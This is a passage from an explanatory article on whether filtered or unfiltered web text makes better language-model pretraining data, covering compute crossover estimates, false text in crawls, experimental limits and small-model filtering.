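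- Fix training at 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V4 model.
- Fix training at four epochs. Stern and colleagues describe four as roughly the number of passes that earlier work found to be nearly as good as fresh text.

On each path, every network size gives one point relating sample size to the compute at the crossing. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line fits each path's points with an R² above 0.99, and both lines predict that the full crawl becomes the better training set at about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

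The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the two paths reach 10³⁰ FLOPs with networks that differ tenfold in size. At 600 tokens per parameter, the network would have about 17 trillion parameters and go through the crawl about 42 times. At four epochs, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. Both are far larger than today's networks, which have about a trillion. The good fit is also based on at most five points per line. The estimate is more than a billion times the roughly 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs at which the 1-billion-parameter network beat RefinedWeb on the 10-billion-token sample.

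Still, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* offers some independent support. Its formula for the best keep rate on a lightly cleaned crawl reaches 100% at about 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. Rounding in the formula's exponent alone could move that figure by a factor of ten either way, and the formula describes training without repetition, so the close match is partly luck. The paper's formula for its other pool reaches 100% with far less compute.

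Mohri and colleagues compare 10³⁰ FLOPs with about 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest training runs, which is the research institute Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. In December 2026, the statistics site Our World in Data put the new record, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶, so 10³⁰ is about 1,100 times larger. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs in a little over four years.

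The comparison is rough. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, its figures could be off by 3-fold to 31-fold in either direction, depending on how much a developer has disclosed. The figures also include fine-tuning after pretraining, while the 10³⁰ estimate covers pretraining alone. That estimate is for beating RefinedWeb, a fairly loose filter that keeps 13% of the text. The paper has no estimate for the English filter, which keeps more than twice as much, so its text should take longer to run out.

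### False text

Random strings are harmless partly because they don't contradict anything. Mohri and colleagues expect text that gives wrong answers to do harm. A network that often sees "The capital of France is Copenhagen" should learn the wrong capital, however large it is.

Researchers searched a web crawl for pages that matched keywords from questions in four subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions, no page contradicted the answer. Most of the matching pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer.

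This is a small check on exam subjects, which the researchers picked partly because their keywords are rare. The results might be worse for health advice or politics, and the researchers acknowledge that a model trained on the whole crawl probably learns some inaccuracies.

Their appendix works out when a filter would help. It assumes that a large network answers a question by a kind of vote among similar training texts. If P is the share of that vote for the right answer, a filter lowers the loss on the question by

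gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) × k)

where k is the share of wrong texts that the filter keeps divided by the share of right texts that it keeps. For astronomy, P is about 0.94 if all the matching pages count equally. A perfect filter has k = 0 and would lower the loss by only 0.07. If half of the texts were wrong, the same filter would lower it by 0.69.

A filter can also do harm. If it keeps 2% of the correct texts and 3% of the wrong ones, k is 1.5 and the loss on the astronomy questions rises by 0.03. Quality classifiers respond to a page's style and subject as much as to its accuracy, so a confident, well-written false page may get through more easily than a clumsy but correct forum post.

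### Limits of the experiments

Loss is the main measure, and it probably favours looser filters than benchmarks do. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filtering could raise benchmark accuracy while making a model worse at predicting good text. Mohri and colleagues' benchmark results show the same trend as their losses but are noisy and cover only easy questions.

Ru and colleagues found another case where lower loss did not mean more useful outputs. Networks trained with noise clustered around certain tokens had a lower loss on clean text than networks trained with evenly spread noise. But a simple classifier built on their outputs averaged 69.8% on four text classification tasks, against 71.1% for the evenly spread noise. The difference vanished with a slightly more complex classifier, so this is at most a mild reason to distrust loss as a measure of usefulness.

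None of the networks were trained further after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. It is an open question whether models pretrained on unfiltered text respond as well to that stage as models pretrained on filtered text.

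In these experiments, the filtered text falls behind because networks train on it repeatedly until further passes add little. Methods that get more from repeated text would therefore delay the point at which unfiltered text overtakes it. Stern and colleagues cite work in which heavy regularisation and averaging several networks kept improving results well after ordinary training had begun to overfit. Mohri and colleagues tuned only weight decay. Better methods would also help the unfiltered sample, but probably less, because each of its pages repeats less often.

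They also used only dense networks, in which every parameter works on every token, whereas many large models are mixtures of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that dense networks of 80 million parameters could repeat text eight times with little damage, while mixture-of-experts networks with 80 million parameters active at a time began to get worse at four. The crossing points could move either way for mixtures of experts, because these networks would exhaust the filtered text sooner but also couldn't repeat the whole crawl as often.

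The full crawl contains a larger share of duplicate pages than a small random sample does, so its 240 trillion tokens are less useful for training than the scaling implies. The sample also predates most AI-written web text. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion, but say the effect of AI-written text is unclear.

### Why small models still benefit from filtering

The useful number for builders of small models is the size of the text pool relative to the network. In the experiments, unfiltered text beat RefinedWeb when the pool had up to about 10 tokens per parameter, but not when it had 45 or more. The full crawl has about 17,000 tokens per parameter for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 140,000 for SmolLM2. If a similar limit applies to the full crawl, no small model is close to the size at which unfiltered text would be the better choice.

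The 15-million-parameter network still did better with filtered text after training on 100 billion tokens. That is about 6,700 tokens per parameter, almost the same as SmolLM2. Training a small model on the full crawl would also be impractical because of the compute required. A single pass would take phi-3-mini about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, some 70 times what Microsoft used to train it.

Small models rarely run out of filtered text. SmolLM2's 11 trillion training tokens equal about three passes over DCLM-Baseline alone. When filtered and random text are available in equal amounts and neither has to be repeated much, models trained on the filtered text do better. *TBDFiltering* (2026), for example, reports clear gains on eight tasks for models of several sizes, using Google's Gemma 3 design and 172 billion tokens of web text.

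Some developers repeat text in training even when more is available. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models with 6 and 20 billion parameters, of which 0.6 and 2 billion are in use at a time. In the first stage of training, both went through the same 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text four times, because the team had earlier found that repeating good text can beat a single pass over a larger collection of lower average quality. Jha and colleagues saw such models begin to degrade at about four passes.

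Unfiltered text can be the better choice even for a small model when very little text is available. Jha and colleagues trained networks of 80 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens in total. At any given amount of repetition, a larger share of filtered text from DCLM-Baseline gave a lower loss. But the filter keeps only about one token in 40, so a builder with a pool of 1.6 billion tokens would have to repeat the filtered part dozens of times. When the researchers compared 32 passes over filtered text with one pass over unfiltered text, the unfiltered text did better. They think a filter of intermediate strictness would probably beat both. Such a shortage of text is unusual in English, but a builder could easily face it in a language with few web pages or on a narrow technical subject.
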